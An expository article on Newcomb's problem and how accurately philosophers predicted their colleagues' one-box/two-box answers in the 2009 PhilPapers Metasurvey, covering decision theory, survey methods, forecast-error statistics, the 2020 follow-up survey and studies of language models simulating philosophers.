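# How well philosophers predicted their colleagues' answers to Newcomb's problem in the 2009 PhilPapers metasurvey

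## Newcomb's problem and the two surveys of 2009

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. The agent may take one box or two, after a very reliable predictor has already acted on a forecast of that choice. Two respectable principles of rational choice lead to opposite answers. In late 2009 the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers included the problem among the thirty questions they asked their colleagues in the PhilPapers Survey. In a companion questionnaire, the Metasurvey, they asked people to predict how philosophers at leading departments would answer. Among the philosophers who picked a side, 59.6% favoured taking both boxes. The average prediction was 60.0%, but individual predictions were off by almost 16 percentage points on average.

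### Two arguments about two boxes

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem in 1960 but never published it. The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick heard of it through a mutual friend, the physicist Martin Kruskal, and made it famous in a 1969 essay. *Newcomb's Problem*, Spencer's review of a 2018 essay collection with the same title, gives the usual version. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. Yesterday a predictor forecast whether the agent would take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Nozick added that the predictor also leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin. The agent knows all this and now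 has to choose.

| | Opaque box holds the million | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. One-boxing then has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0, which is $990,000. Two-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, which is $11,000. The expected value of one-boxing is therefore ninety times as high. *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre*, a 2026 French chapter about the problem's popular history, gives the general formula. With accuracy p, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000. One-boxing has the higher expected value whenever p exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss.

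The opposing argument doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy. The predictor finished work yesterday, so the million is already either in the box or not. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if it is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't. Because two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column of the table, the agent doesn't need to know which column is the actual one. Decision theorists call this dominance reasoning.

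Behind the two answers stand two general theories. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that is the best news about the outcome. Its best-known version is Richard Jeffrey's, in which the agent weights each payoff by its probability given that she performs the act, as in the $990,000 calculation. Most philosophers already knew Jeffrey's theory in 1969, according to a Cambridge University Press preface, *Preface to this edition* (2016), and Nozick framed the problem as a collision between that theory and dominance. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. One-boxing is excellent evidence that the million is in the box, but it does nothing to put it there. A causal decision theorist therefore gives the million some probability q and uses the same q for both acts. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000,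 two-boxing is worth that plus $1,000, and no value of q changes the order. (A later rival, functional decision theory, also recommends one-boxing, on grounds of its own.)

Nozick used a parallel case to explain why someone might disregard evidence as strong as the predictor's record. He retold it in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a *Scientific American* column of March 1974 that consists mostly of Nozick's text. A man knows that one of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that causes death in the mid-thirties and also a tendency toward the scholarly life. The man would somewhat prefer being an academic to being a baseball player, however long he lives. But choosing the academic life would be evidence that he has the gene, so he chooses baseball. Nozick thought this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's parentage is already settled, and his choice changes only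 what he and others can infer about it.

Nozick did not think the example resolved the problem. He wrote that anyone who uses a clear case to settle a hard one must also explain why the hard case is hard. He applied the same rule to one-boxers who said the problem was no different from one in which the agent openly moves first.

Nearly all one-boxers leave with a million dollars, and nearly all two-boxers leave with a thousand. One-boxers cite this as evidence for their choice, in what philosophers call the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. Two-boxers reply that this compares people who had different opportunities, since the one-boxers mostly faced a full box. Among people who faced the same contents, two-boxers are always $1,000 richer. Arif Ahmed, who edited the 2018 collection, accepts that opportunities must be equal but measures them by what the agent's own intention gives her evidence about.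 By that measure, everyone who meets the predictor has the same opportunities, and one-boxers do better on average. Spencer is unconvinced because someone choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 looks better placed than someone choosing between nothing and $1,000, whatever the two of them believe.

One-boxers and two-boxers agree on the facts and the arithmetic. They disagree mainly about whether the agent should hold the contents of the box fixed when she compares her options. A two-boxer can concede that if she woke up with no memory of her choice, she would be delighted to learn that she had taken one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, a recent experimental paper, explains that the causal decision theorist James Joyce makes this concession. Joyce distinguishes an act's value as news from its value as a means, and holds that the agent should choose only on the basis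 of the second.

### What people believed about the split before 2009

In 1969, Nozick reported that he had tried the problem on friends and students. Almost everyone found the answer obvious, he wrote, but "these people seem to divide almost evenly on the problem", and many thought the other half was being silly. This was his impression, and he had no count to support it. Many later pieces repeat the remark, including Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002).

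Counts came from the readers of *Scientific American*. Martin Gardner, who wrote the magazine's column on mathematical games, presented the problem in July 1973, and according to Benford (2010), a physicist who had worked with Newcomb, Gardner said the topic drew more mail than any other column. Gardner handed the letters, more than 650 pages of them, to Nozick. The column of March 1974 sorts the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox:

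- 89 were for taking only the opaque box.
- 37 were for taking both.
- 13 held that the conditions were impossible or inconsistent.
- 5 recommended some form of cheating.
- 4 maintained that the predictor could not exist.

Of the 126 readers who chose, 71% were one-boxers. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* gives a larger tally of 652 replies, 483 of them (74%) for one box. The 1974 column has no such count, but the two proportions are close. Neither sample was random, since the respondents had just read a case for each side and cared enough to write in. Isaac Asimov was among the two-boxers because he saw taking both boxes as a vote for free will, however futile. Benford recalls that Newcomb himself would have taken one box: "why fight a God-like being?"

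Most participants in two small experiments also took one box. In 1979 MacCrimmon and Larson found 17 one-boxers among 19 participants. In 1992 Shafir and Tversky replaced the mysterious being with a computer program that drew on a database of earlier choices, to keep participants from thinking their choice could change the prediction, and 26 of 40 still took one box. It is still unclear how much lay answers depend on the belief that a choice can change the prediction. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports a one-boxing majority in its first study and a two-boxing majority in its second, which was stricter about ruling out backward causation.

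A philosopher who relied on these numbers in 2009 would have expected one-boxers to lead comfortably, while one who relied on Nozick would have expected a tie. None of the counts was of professional philosophers, who had by then spent decades arguing about CDT.

### The Survey

Bourget and Chalmers, who direct PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, ran the Survey on the web from 8 November to 1 December 2009. They describe its design in *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2013). Ideally they would have written to every professional philosopher in the world, but national associations don't generally share their members' addresses, so the Survey went to the regular faculty of 99 leading departments: 62 in the United States, 18 in the United Kingdom, 7 elsewhere in Europe, 7 in Canada and 5 in Australasia. Of these, 89 were doctorate-granting departments in English-speaking countries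 rated at least 1.9 in the Philosophical Gourmet Report, a ranking of graduate programmes. After taking advice, Bourget and Chalmers added the other ten because they judged them comparably strong in analytic philosophy, the tradition that dominates English-speaking departments.

The target faculty consisted of 1,972 people. The organisers emailed each of them an invitation, and sent reminders after one week and after two to those who hadn't responded. Of the 1,972, 931 (47.2%) completed the Survey. Anyone else could also take it, which brought the total to 3,226, but the organisers had much less control over who the others were and based their main results on the target faculty.

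The 47% response rate was high enough for the results to be useful, but it left room for bias. Bourget and Chalmers checked for this where they could, using names and affiliations. Men responded more often than women (48% against 37.7%), and Australasians more often than Canadians (55.6% against 41.5%). Correcting for these differences changed each main answer by less than one percentage point. This suggests that differences in response by sex and region had little effect, but people with a particular view of Newcomb's problem may still have been more likely to respond. The tilt towards analytic philosophy was deliberate, as the results were meant to describe departments of this kind, not philosophy worldwide.

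The full wording of the item was "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?", with no description of the boxes, the sums or the predictor. PhilPapers defended such short labels on its information page for respondents, saying that longer explanations are "inevitably tendentious" and need explaining in turn. Respondents were free to look things up, and many would have had reason to, since this was the only decision theory question among the thirty and only 31 of the 931 target faculty who responded listed decision theory as a specialism.

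A respondent could "accept" or "lean toward" either option. The organisers grouped all remaining answers as "other", and PhilPapers' *The Survey questions* lists ten of them. Respondents could endorse both options or neither, take a position in between or a different one altogether, say that the question was too unclear, or deny that there was any fact to be right about. They could also say that they didn't know the issue well enough or hadn't made up their minds, choose a catch-all "other", or skip the question. This grouping put philosophers who had never heard of Newcomb's problem in the same category as those who had studied it for years and thought it ill-posed. David Wolpert and Gregory Benford defended the latter view in 2013, arguing that the standard story is vague enough to fit two incompatible games, each with its own correct answer.

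### The Metasurvey

Bourget and Chalmers asked for predictions as well as views because, they argued, received wisdom in a field probably depends less on what most people believe than on what most people think most people believe. A philosopher who wrongly thinks a premise is unpopular will defend it at unnecessary length or leave it out.

The questionnaire, *The Philosophical Metasurvey*, survives as a printout dated 12 November 2009. Its introduction addresses people who "should have already answered" the Survey. It describes the target population as about 2,000 regular faculty in 100 leading departments (the final list had 99) and gives the breakdown by region, so forecasters knew whose answers to predict. The organisers encouraged them to answer as many questions as they could but let them skip any.

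Newcomb's problem is number 19 in the printout. The screen first repeated the original item, with a link to the form on which Survey respondents had seen it. Below that, forecasters entered the percentage of the target group they expected to choose answers from each of three sets: "accept" or "lean toward" two boxes, "accept" or "lean toward" one box, and all the "other" answers, including skipping. The form opened at 0 for two boxes, 0 for one box and 100 for "other", so forecasters had to move points out of "other" to register a prediction.

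The task was harder than guessing which side was ahead. Even someone who was sure that philosophers favoured two boxes by three to two had to estimate how many would decline to choose, which depends as much on how people fill in surveys as on what they think about the problem. The form also collected only one figure for each set, so the records don't distinguish a forecaster with a firm basis for an estimate of 60% from one who guessed.

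Bourget and Chalmers write in their paper that the Metasurvey began immediately after the Survey and ended on 8 December, but also that they conducted the two simultaneously. Most likely, people went on to the Metasurvey once they had finished the Survey, and the Metasurvey stayed open a week longer.

The organisers considered offering a prize to whoever came closest to the true figures, but decided against it so as not to encourage people too strongly to guess where they had no idea, as they explain in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*. As a result, nobody had a material reason to think hard about question 19.

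The Metasurvey was completed by 727 people, about 23% of those who had taken the Survey. They included 216 of the target faculty (about 11% of that group), 221 other philosophers with a faculty post or a doctorate, and 210 graduate students. Bourget and Chalmers attribute the lower turnout to the effort involved, which is plausible because each of the thirty questions required at least three numbers. The 216 target faculty had volunteered for both the Survey and the longer Metasurvey. The organisers chose to analyse this group's predictions so that the forecasters came from the same population as the people whose answers they were predicting.

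## What philosophers predicted and how close they came

Of the 931 target faculty who completed the Survey, 292 (31.4%) accepted or leaned toward two boxes and 198 (21.3%) accepted or leaned toward one, according to PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results*. The remaining 441 (47.4%) gave some "other" answer.

Most of the people in the "other" group did not object to the question. Bourget and Chalmers report that 23.5% of all respondents said they were insufficiently familiar with the issue, 13.3% were agnostic or undecided, 4.7% skipped the question and 2.0% found it too unclear to answer. The rest of the group, including anyone who thought there was no fact of the matter, made up about 4% of respondents. Only one of the thirty questions, on the nature of time, drew a larger "other" share (58.2%). Two-boxers were somewhat firmer than one-boxers, with about two-thirds accepting their answer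 outright, compared with 55% of one-boxers.

### Removing the "other" answers

Before scoring the predictions, Bourget and Chalmers dropped the "other" answers from both the survey results and each forecaster's numbers, and rescaled the rest to 100%. The survey had 292 answers for two boxes and 198 for one, so the normalised share for two-boxing was 292 / 490 = 59.6%. Suppose someone had predicted 45% for two boxes, 30% for one and 25% for "other". Those figures miss the raw results by 13.6, 8.7 and 22.4 points. Normalised, the prediction for two boxes becomes 45 / 75 = 60%, which misses by 0.4 points.

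Bourget and Chalmers measured accuracy only on the split among those who took a side, because forecasters consistently and greatly underestimated the "other" answers. They thought this might reflect mistakes about how colleagues fill in surveys more than mistakes about their philosophical views. That explanation is reasonable, but it fits Newcomb's problem less well than most questions. Nearly a quarter of the respondents said they didn't know the issue well enough, and a forecaster who expected them to have a view was wrong about the profession as well as about survey habits. The paper doesn't report how far forecasters missed the "other" share on this question.

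### The scores

The average normalised prediction for two-boxing was 60.0%, so the mean error was 0.4 points. Only one of the thirty questions had a more accurate average. Individual forecasters did much worse, with a mean absolute error of 15.7 points, slightly more than the 14.79 points that Bourget and Chalmers found across all questions. A forecaster who was off by 15.7 points would have predicted either a one-boxing majority, with two-boxing at 44%, or a three-to-one majority for two-boxing.

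Of the 13,074 individual estimates charted in the paper, covering all the questions, about a quarter were within 5 points of the result and 45% were within 10, but 27% missed by more than 20. Philosophers outside the target faculty did a little worse, with a mean absolute error of 16.66 points. Even someone who had seen results from the Survey's trial runs made informal predictions that wrongly gave four views substantial majorities, according to their forum post on PhilPapers' *Results, Analysis and Discussion* page.

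### Why the average did better than its members

An average prediction can be nearly right even when individual predictions are far off, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The two published error figures show how evenly they balanced. Mean absolute error adds the overestimates and underestimates together, while mean error subtracts the underestimates from the overestimates. With a sum of 15.7 and a difference of 0.4, overestimates contributed about 8.05 points and underestimates about 7.65.

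The result was quite different for the trolley problem, which asked whether one ought to divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. Philosophers favoured diverting it by 89.9% to 10.1%, and forecasters had a mean absolute error of 20.8 points and a mean error of −19.5. By the same arithmetic, underestimates contributed about 20.15 points and overestimates 0.65. Overestimates contributed so little partly because a forecast could exceed 89.9% by at most 10.1 points, so averaging the forecasts cancelled very little of the error.

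For squared errors there is an exact rule:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the guesses

The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their average. The rule follows from splitting each forecaster's error into two parts, the difference between the guess and the average guess, and the difference between the average guess and the true figure. The squared error is the sum of the squares of the two parts plus twice their product. The second part is the same for everyone and the first parts sum to zero across the group, so the products average to zero. The average squared error is therefore the variance plus the squared error of the average guess.

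Five invented guesses, scored against the true 59.6%, come close to the real figures:

| Guess | Error | Squared error | Squared distance from the average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | −24.6 | 605.16 | 625 |
| 45 | −14.6 | 213.16 | 225 |
| 60 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 75 | 15.4 | 237.16 | 225 |
| 85 | 25.4 | 645.16 | 625 |
| **Average: 60** | **0.4** | **340.16** | **340** |

The squared error of the average forecast is 340.16 − 340 = 0.16, so the average is off by 0.4 points. The five individual forecasts have a mean absolute error of 16.08 points, and four of them are off by about 15 points or more.

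Researchers who study group judgment call this rule the diversity prediction theorem. As *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) points out, the relationship is equivalent to the definition of sample variance, so it would hold even for guesses made by rolling dice. It therefore doesn't show that diverse opinions make a crowd accurate, although some have read it that way. Adding 15 to each of the five guesses would leave their diversity unchanged, but their average would rise to 75 and miss by 15.4.

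*Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses that the theorem guarantees only that the squared error of the average guess is never greater than the average squared error of the individual guesses. The average can still be further off than most of the guesses. If four people guessed the correct figure, 59.6, and a fifth guessed 0, the average would be 47.7, which is worse than four of the five guesses. The theorem explains how the guesses could have a mean error of 0.4 but a mean absolute error of 15.7. It doesn't explain why they centred on 60 rather than 45 or 75.

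Philosophers' predictions of non-philosophers' judgments showed a similar gap between the group and its members. In 2013 Billy Dunaway, Anna Edmonds and David Manley asked faculty and graduate students to predict the outcomes of four experiments on ordinary people's intuitions, and between 79% and 93% got each one right. Liao's *Are Philosophers Good Intuition Predictors?* used the same data to score each philosopher instead of each experiment, and found that only 48.1% of the 237 who had made at least three predictions got all of theirs right. Liao argues that individual accuracy matters more for the way philosophers work. This also applies to Newcomb's problem, because a philosopher deciding how much defence two-boxing needs in a paper relies on her own guess rather than the average of 216 guesses.

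### Knowledge or a habit of guessing

The average guess came so close partly by luck. Individual guesses missed by 15.7 points on average, and since their mean was almost exactly right, their standard deviation (a measure of their spread) must have been at least about 15.7 points. With 216 forecasters, the standard error of the mean, which measures how much it would vary from one such group to another, is then at least 15.7 / √216, or about 1.1 points. Even if the guesses of target faculty in general centred exactly on 59.6%, the average guess of a new group of 216 would fall within 0.4 points of that figure less than a third of the time.

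The true standard error was probably larger, because forecasters could skip questions. If all 216 had entered a figure for every answer, there would have been 15,120 estimates instead of 13,074. Forecasters may well have skipped Newcomb's problem more often than most questions, because many philosophers didn't know it. A safer estimate is that the average was precise to within two or three points.

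There is also a less flattering explanation for the hit. Bourget and Chalmers counted five questions on which the average prediction came within 1.2 points of the result. Here they are, followed by three of the worst misses:

| Answer | Average prediction | Result | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgments motivate by their very nature | 54.0% | 54.0% | 12.1 |
| Newcomb's problem: two boxes | 60.0% | 59.6% | 15.7 |
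| A person rebuilt from new matter by a teletransporter survives | 54.5% | 53.7% | 15.6 |
| The meaning of a proper name is just its bearer | 55.6% | 54.6% | 14.6 |
| Naturalism (roughly, philosophy is continuous with science) | 67.0% | 65.8% | 13.5 |
| Moral judgments express beliefs | 60.1% | 79.5% | 21.3 |
| Scientific realism (roughly, good theories describe a real, unobserved world) | 67.0% | 86.6% | 20.3 |
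| Trolley problem: divert the trolley | 70.5% | 89.9% | 20.8 |

Four of the five hits are on questions where the true share was between 53% and 60%. When the majority was large, forecasters mostly predicted a moderate one. People who tend to guess a moderate majority whatever the question would produce this pattern, and they would look well informed when the majority was in fact moderate.

The published figures allow a rough test on the twenty-one of the thirty questions that offered two answers. The answer that forecasters expected to lead had an average prediction of 61.6% and an average result of 66.9%. Someone who entered 60% for that answer every time would have missed by 11.5 points on average, while the forecasters' average predictions missed by 10.0. (Forecasters expected an exact tie on one question, and there the calculation assigns the 60% to the answer that won.) So once the likely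 winner was known, the forecasters' views about its margin improved on a flat 60% by only about a point and a half. Of these questions, Newcomb's problem is the one where a flat 60% was closest to the actual result.

At least one respondent guessed in nearly this way. In a forum thread titled *How did you do on the Metasurvey?*, this person described seeing the thirty questions as a single contest between classical and newer positions, with the profession about evenly divided. The respondent therefore entered 45% for one side and 40% for the other, except in a few clear cases. These guesses were off by an average of 18.6 points per answer and ranked 575th out of 728. Kerr (2009) reported an average error of 11.6 points in the same thread. People who weighed each question separately may therefore have been more accurate, but two scores that people chose to post are weak evidence for this.

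With a habit of this kind, forecasters could average 60% without any of them guessing it. Suppose three-quarters of them thought two-boxing was ahead and entered 70% for it, while the other quarter thought one-boxing was ahead and entered 30% for two-boxing. The average would be 60% and the mean absolute error would be 15.2 points, close to the real one, yet nobody would have come within ten points of the true figure, 59.6%. The average would have depended on how many people thought each side was ahead and how large a lead they usually guess, not on estimates of the true figure. The published figures can't rule this out, because they don't break down the individual Newcomb guesses.

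Still, the forecasters did put two-boxing ahead, and chance can't explain that. Their average prediction of 60% was ten points above an even split, while the standard error would be only two or three points even with the widest spread of guesses that the error figures allow. They also had some reasons to expect a different result. Nozick had reported a tie, most of the magazine readers who wrote in had chosen one box, and the graduate students who took the Survey favoured one-boxing too. The forecasts also varied by question. On the two-way questions, the average predictions for the expected leader ranged from 50% to 76%, and the highest was for atheism, which had one of the largest majorities.

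Philosophers collectively predicted the more popular answer correctly on 18 of the 21 two-way questions, so their success on Newcomb's problem was not unusual. The result is good evidence that they knew two-boxing was ahead, but much weaker evidence that they knew by how much.

### Own views and other influences on accuracy

While the results were coming out, a poster on the survey site's forum wondered which way people's own opinions would bias their predictions. Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, but the poster thought philosophers often feel like "a lonely voice of truth in a crowd of errors".

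Across the whole Metasurvey, Bourget and Chalmers found that respondents slightly underestimated the popularity of their own views, by 2.52 points on average, and overestimated that of opposing views by 1.37 points. The effect was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but they published no separate figures for two-boxers and one-boxers.

Modesty may not be the cause, because on most questions most philosophers hold the majority view, and forecasters underestimated majorities. They would therefore have underestimated support for their own views on average even if those views hadn't influenced their guesses. Based on the published results and errors for all thirty questions, this alone would produce an average error of roughly −4 points, assuming that the forecasters' views were distributed like those of the target faculty as a whole. The recorded figure of −2.52 is closer to zero, so people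 who held a view probably guessed a little higher for it than their opponents did, which is a weak form of the psychologists' effect. Either way, a bias of a few points can't account for individual misses of almost 16.

Some traits correlated with accuracy, but again only over the questionnaire as a whole. PhilPapers' *Correlations* measures accuracy as each person's average normalised error with the sign reversed. Year of birth had the strongest correlation (0.286), with younger philosophers doing better, but it accounts for only about 8% of the variation in scores. Accuracy also correlated with having a doctorate from the United States (0.21), being willing to divert the trolley (0.22), and believing in a priori knowledge (0.24), which is knowledge that doesn't rest on experience.

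Bourget and Chalmers were struck by how many of the views associated with accurate predictions were more popular than forecasters generally expected. A weak tendency to think one's own view popular would explain this, because people who held one of these views would have guessed higher for it and so come closer to the actual figure.

No such advantage was possible on Newcomb's problem, because the average prediction was already right. Neither two-boxing nor one-boxing appears among the correlates of accuracy in PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations*, which includes only correlations of at least 0.1. Specialising in decision theory doesn't appear there either, but its absence means little. If the 31 specialists who took the Survey went on to the Metasurvey at the same rate as their colleagues, only about seven made predictions.

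## What the predictions were taken to show, from the 2014 paper to the 2020 survey

### Received wisdom

Bourget and Chalmers collected predictions because they thought that received wisdom probably depends on what philosophers think their colleagues believe. Authors can use received views as premises without argument, and readers expect anyone who rejects those views to say why. Suppose most philosophers were dualists, who deny that the mind is wholly physical, but most of them thought their colleagues were physicalists. Dualists would still have to argue for their view, while physicalists could assume theirs.

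Their main example concerns the distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean ("bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which also depend on how the world is. An author accepts the distinction and thinks it would strengthen her article, but leaves it out only because she believes a large majority of philosophers reject it. If a large majority in fact accept it, her mistake about her colleagues has made the article worse by her own standards. The Metasurvey gave this example some support. Forecasters on average predicted an even split, while 70.6% of the philosophers who took a side accepted the distinction. Individual guesses missed by 23.2 points on average, and nearly all of that error came from underestimating how many accepted it.

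The average prediction for Newcomb's problem needed no correction, but many individual predictions did. A philosopher who expected 85% of her colleagues to take both boxes might use CDT as a premise without defending it, and so fail to persuade readers who reject two-boxing, who make up two in five of those with a view. One who expected 35% might use half a paper to defend two-boxing to readers who mostly agreed already. The published result corrects both predictions. Neither answer has much claim to be received wisdom, since only 31.4% of all respondents favoured two-boxing, the more popular one.

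The average also doesn't show how many forecasters thought two-boxing was the majority view, which is what received wisdom depends on in Bourget and Chalmers' account. Suppose four-fifths of the forecasters had predicted an exact tie, and the other fifth had predicted that everyone would take both boxes. The average would be 60% and the mean absolute error 15.8 points, almost exactly the recorded figures, yet only one forecaster in five would have believed that most philosophers were two-boxers. The real guesses surely didn't look like this, but the number of forecasters who put two-boxing ahead, which matters most for this argument, hasn't been published.

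### Majority opinion as evidence

Bourget and Chalmers also considered a bolder use of the Survey, as a guide to which philosophical views are true. They did not claim that it is one, because philosophy has arguably converged less over time than science has. In favor of the claim, philosophers have spent years on these questions, and people routinely treat agreement among scientists as strong evidence about evolution or climate change.

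The economist Bryan Caplan was just as wary when he wrote about the results on Econlib in December 2009. He had earlier asked philosophers what they considered themselves expert at. They largely accepted that they were skilled at describing other philosophers' views accurately and at checking arguments for validity and consistency, but none claimed that the profession was good at finding true answers. The Metasurvey casts a little doubt on the first skill, although explaining what Hume thought is a different task from estimating how many colleagues agree with him.

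Robin Hanson, another economist, was more willing to defer. In his blog post *Majoritarian Philosophy*, he reported that he could comfortably accept the most popular professional answer on 25 of the 30 questions. He also listed several indicators of philosophical truth that the results offered, including whether an answer was more popular than the forecasters had predicted.

### The "surprisingly popular" rule

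Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) set out a formal defence of this indicator in full in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. Their rule is to choose the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, even if another answer wins the vote.

They illustrate it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it as a large, historic city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg and expect to be outnumbered. As a result, more people answer "no" than the average prediction suggests.

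Prelec and colleagues model this with two possible worlds. If Philadelphia is not the capital, 60% of people vote yes, and if it is, 90% do. Everyone knows both percentages but not which world is the actual one, and each person treats her own opinion as evidence about that. To get definite figures, suppose the two worlds are equally likely at the outset:

- A yes voter gives a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6 to Philadelphia's being the capital. She predicts a yes vote of 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%.
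- A no voter gives it a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2, and predicts 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%.
- In the actual world 60% vote yes, so the average prediction is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66% = 73.2%.

"Yes" gets 60% of the vote against a prediction of 73.2%, while "no" gets 40% against 26.8%, so the rule correctly picks "no". It works because every voter predicts a "yes" share between 60% and 90%, while the actual share is at the end of that range that matches the actual world, here 60%. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) notes that with a large enough crowd of such voters, the rule is certain to find the right answer even if the average voter does worse than chance. Real voters are less orderly, but across 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, Prelec and colleagues found that the rule made 21.3% fewer errors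 than a majority vote.

Hanson applied the indicator to two of the PhilPapers questions, whether aesthetic value is objective and whether moral realism is true, but not to Newcomb's problem. Nobody else appears to have published that calculation for Newcomb's problem, so the one below is new. It uses the normalised figures.

| Answer | Average prediction | Actual share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
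| Two boxes | 60.0% | 59.6% | −0.4 |
| One box | 40.0% | 40.4% | +0.4 |

One-boxing is the surprisingly popular answer, because its share of the vote was 0.4 points higher than the average prediction. But the average prediction is precise only to within two or three points, and the vote has a standard error of about two points if the 490 philosophers who took a side count as a sample. Repeating both surveys could easily reverse the sign of that difference, so the rule can't be used to choose between the two answers.

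Guessing by the forecasters adds to the uncertainty. Prelec and colleagues note that people who find prediction too hard tend to enter an even split or a random figure, which moves the rule's result towards majority opinion. Nobody has published how many of the Newcomb forecasters entered 50%, but if a fifth did, the others averaged 62.5%, and support for one-boxing exceeded their prediction by 2.9 points.

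The forecasters' habit of predicting moderate majorities is a bigger problem on the other questions. When the real majority is large, this habit makes the majority answer "surprisingly popular" whether or not it is true. The rule picks the majority answer on 14 of the 21 two-way questions and the minority answer on six, with an exact tie on the remaining one. On four of those six, including Newcomb's problem, the gap between prediction and result is 1.1 points or less. Moral realism, which Hanson had been strongly tempted to reject, is among the 14, with an average prediction of 52.9% and a result of 67.0%. He took its surprising popularity as one of several reasons to consider changing his mind, but the forecasters' caution could have produced the same gap.

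Applying the rule to Newcomb's problem is also questionable in principle, because it assumes that two-boxing would have more supporters if it were correct than if it were not, and that forecasters have some idea of the difference. The parallel assumption about Philadelphia is easy to accept, because some people have learned about Harrisburg and others haven't. Two-boxers have no comparable fact that others lack, and philosophers who know the problem well generally know both arguments. Prelec and colleagues recommend their rule even for questions that nobody can check, such as legal disputes and artistic merit, but warn that it can't do better than the evidence voters have. Still, anyone who thinks that philosophers' votes tend towards the truth has already accepted much of the evidential claim that Bourget and Chalmers declined to make.

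### The 2020 survey

Bourget and Chalmers ran the survey again in October and November 2020, keeping the original thirty questions unchanged and adding seventy new ones. To measure change, they selected 100 departments using much the same criteria as for the 99 departments in 2009. Of the 2,407 philosophers in those departments, 648 (27%) completed the survey. They also surveyed a much broader population of 7,685 faculty in English-speaking countries and philosophers elsewhere who publish in English, of whom 1,785 (23%) completed it. Except in the last row, the table gives the Newcomb results as percentages of everyone who completed each survey.

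| | 2009 target faculty | 2020, comparable departments | 2020, broader population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes | 31.4% | 31.2% | 23.4% |
| One box | 21.3% | 20.1% | 18.7% |
| Two-boxing, normalised | 59.6% | 60.8% | 55.6% |

In the comparable departments, the normalised share favouring two boxes rose slightly, and the average prediction from 2009 would have missed the new share by only 0.8 points. With about 330 people taking a side, that share has a standard error of nearly three points, so the small rise doesn't show that two-boxing became more popular. Among members of the 2009 target faculty who also answered in 2020, the share favouring two boxes was similarly steady, at 60.2% of those who took a side in 2009 and 60.7% in 2020, though some of them may have changed their minds in opposite directions.

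The main published figures for the broader population are quite different, at 39.0% for two boxes and 31.2% for one. They exclude everyone who skipped the question or was insufficiently familiar with it, about 40% of those who completed the survey, whereas the 2009 figures count these people under "other". Counted the 2009 way, two-boxing was at 23.4%, down from 31.4% in 2009. The apparent gain of almost eight points comes from comparing figures that were counted differently. The 2020 survey also made it easier to endorse more than one answer, and the main figures count people who did so once under each, though very few did on Newcomb's problem.

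Normalising removes most of the effect of these counting rules, and the difference that remains between the two populations seems to be real. If nearly all the respondents from the comparable departments also belong to the broader group, the philosophers outside those departments split about 51 to 49 in favour of two boxes, close to the even split Nozick reported in 1969. The 2009 forecasters knew they were predicting the views of leading departments, and their average has remained accurate for those departments. As an estimate for the wider profession in 2020, it would have been more than four points too high.

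The organisers did not ask for predictions again. *PhilPapers Survey 2020* (2020), their planning document, explains that new predictions would hold less interest because the 2009 results had become so familiar. That is a good reason for leaving out the thirty old questions, since many forecasters could have recalled the answers, but a weaker one for leaving out the seventy new questions. Predictions on those would have shown whether philosophers could predict their colleagues' views without a published result to remember. New predictions on the old questions would have had some value too. Bourget and Chalmers had hoped that the first survey would correct false beliefs about the profession, and without new predictions nobody can tell how far it did.

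### Language models as forecasters

No later survey seems to have asked people to predict philosophers' answers on this scale. The nearest successors use language models. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, gave seven models the profiles of 277 real philosophers, with details such as their specialisms and where they earned their doctorates, and had each model answer the 2020 questions as each philosopher. The simulated philosophers disagreed with one another less than the real ones did. With answers scored from 0 to 1, the average variance within a question was 0.062 for the real philosophers and between 0.026 and 0.043 for the models. Further training on philosophers' actual answers made one model better at reproducing how views on different questions go together, but its simulated philosophers still disagreed too little.

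The forecasters of 2009 tended to make the opposite mistake, expecting philosophers to be more evenly divided than they were. Part of the models' error may come from Shi and Haupt running them at a setting that favours the most probable response every time. A model that gave philosophers of a certain kind a 60% chance of two-boxing would then answer "two boxes" for all of them. The models were also from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

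David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, gave AI models the 2020 survey without asking them to answer on anyone else's behalf. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, the models often agreed with one another on questions that divide philosophers. His experiment examines the positions models express, so it doesn't test whether they know what philosophers think.

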